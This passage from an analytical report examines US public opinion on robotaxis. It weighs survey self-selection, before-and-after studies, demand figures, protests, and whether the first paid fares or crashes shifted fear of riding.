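| InTransition | Confident in riding | 76% | 34% in cities with robotaxis, 20% in the general population |

A ride may win people over, as companies would like to conclude, but people who already trust self-driving cars are also more likely to take one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7% of adults had ridden in a self-driving car. If the ride changed nobody's mind, about 20% of comfortable adults and 2.6% of the others must have taken one to produce the survey's figures, making comfortable adults about eight times as likely to ride. That is quite plausible, because adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65. Self-selection alone could therefore explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, though it probably doesn't.

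Some of the people counted as riders in the national survey may never have been in a driverless car. Seven per cent of US adults is nearly 19 million people, which seems high for services in a handful of cities. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo sells rides, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service. Some respondents to the national survey may have counted a trip in a friend's Tesla with the friend behind the wheel.

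Surveying the same people before and after a ride gives better evidence of whether the ride itself improves their views. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Survey Data from Automated Shuttle Pilot in North Carolina* (2026) describes a 13-week shuttle service in a park, where participants' perceptions of safety were 20 percentage points higher after riding than before. However, the passengers had still chosen to board, and a 1.6-mile park route is much gentler than city traffic.

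People who live among robotaxis but haven't ridden in one are also useful evidence, because they did not choose their exposure the way riders did. J.D. Power found them 14 points more confident than the general population. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* also reported more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates. The effect of seeing the cars every day could be larger than 14 points, since the keenest residents have already taken a ride and are no longer counted as non-riders. It could also be smaller, because companies tend to start in cities with many young, well-paid people who like new technology.

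In the Bay Area study, Guirado and colleagues reported that 61% of their whole sample trusted the cars, 4.7 times the national rate of 13%. This figure is especially easy to misuse because nearly half of the sample were passengers, a much higher share than in the general population. If passengers made up 10% of the sample, the same answers would give about 48%.

A company could largely settle whether riding changes people's opinions by offering free rides to randomly chosen residents and later surveying everyone in the draw, including those who declined or never received an offer. The difference between residents who were offered a ride and those who weren't would show the offer's effect, without anyone having to guess who was already keen.

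### Demand and protest

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 US adults which taxi they would choose at the same price and convenience, and 78% chose the one with a human driver, while 9% chose the driverless one. Waymo nevertheless provides more than half a million rides a week. If the average customer takes two rides a week, Waymo needs only 250,000 customers, or about 0.1% of American adults. A company can therefore grow for years without winning over the majority, who still share the road with its cars.

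YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo declined while more of them considered using it. The people whose opinion fell may not be the same people who became interested in riding, or people who dislike the company may still want a ride.

San Francisco has had some of the most visible conflict over self-driving cars. Officials complained in 2023 that the cars were blocking emergency crews, and opponents immobilised cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Yet in a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, published by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% reacted negatively.

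Nobody seems to have published a count of attacks on robotaxis that separates empty cars from occupied ones. An empty car might be an easier target because no one is inside to get hurt or call the police. But robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so a count would mean little without the miles driven empty and occupied.

### Does the first fare get the public's attention?

The national surveys give little evidence that fear or hostility rose after the first fares, as it should have if the public first takes notice when a company sells a ride. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* and Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* report AAA's figures for fear of riding. For Tesla's launch, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), from March, can be compared with its *Driverless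 Cars* from September and then with the May 2026 survey.

| What happened between the surveys | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Uber test car with a safety driver kills a pedestrian, March 2018 | Afraid to ride | 63% | 73% |
| Waymo charges its first fares, with safety drivers, late 2018 | Afraid to ride | 73% | 71% |
| Cruise gets permission to charge for driverless rides, June 2022 | Afraid to ride | 55% | 68% |
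| A Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | Afraid to ride | 68% | 66% |
| Tesla charges its first fares, June 2025 | Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 63% | 64% |
| Tesla tests empty cars, then removes some monitors, December 2025 to January 2026 | Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 64% | 61% |

With samples of about 1,000, a change must be around six points to clearly exceed sampling error, and only two of these changes are that large. One followed the Uber crash. This fits the view of AAA's Greg Brannon, quoted by Insurance Journal (2019), that the lasting fear might come from attention to incidents or from fear of the unknown.

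The other large rise in fear, between 2022 and 2023, came as Cruise began charging for driverless rides. The timing is weak evidence for the claim about fares, because Cruise sold those rides only at night in part of one city, and its cars were also blocking San Francisco streets that year. An annual national survey cannot separate these possible causes. Crashes do not always increase fear either, since it did not rise after the Cruise crash, perhaps because it was already high.

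*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis declined over this period. Paid services grew enormously in those years, but so did the number of widely reported failures.

Local events are more informative. In San Diego, objections began before the first public ride, when the transit agency protested to the CPUC. Local reporters covered both the removal of the safety drivers and the public launch on 1 September. By mid-September, Newsweek had published a story headlined "San Diego Cracks Down on Waymo", which Paoletto later linked to. The timing fits a reaction to the launch, but fares, more cars and more customers all arrived at once, so the fares may have had little to do with it.

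The permit process also makes fares look more important than they are. The DMV holds no public hearings on individual permits, so Californians angry about an empty car blocking their bus may have to wait to object formally until the company applies to the CPUC to charge fares.

The fare itself, by contrast, threatens taxi and ride-hailing drivers, because it turns a test car into a competitor. The undated *Robotaxi Open Letter* from a drivers' union argues for keeping a human in the car on safety grounds, but the union's members also have jobs to protect. However, drivers were still protesting in October 2026, more than three years after the CPUC's vote on driverless fares in San Francisco, so the size of the fleet probably matters more to them than the date of the first paid ride.

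Press attention also increases at times long after the first fare. Paoletto recalls the death of KitKat, a nine-year-old cat that a driverless car ran over in October 2025, and on which Elon Musk commented publicly. She also mentions videos of Waymos breaking traffic laws and getting stuck at railway crossings. These examples suggest that incidents attract more attention than fares, but journalists remember incidents because they were newsworthy. A fair test would count news stories and complaints in several cities, including those where nothing went wrong, for the weeks around the first empty car, the first fare and the first serious crash.
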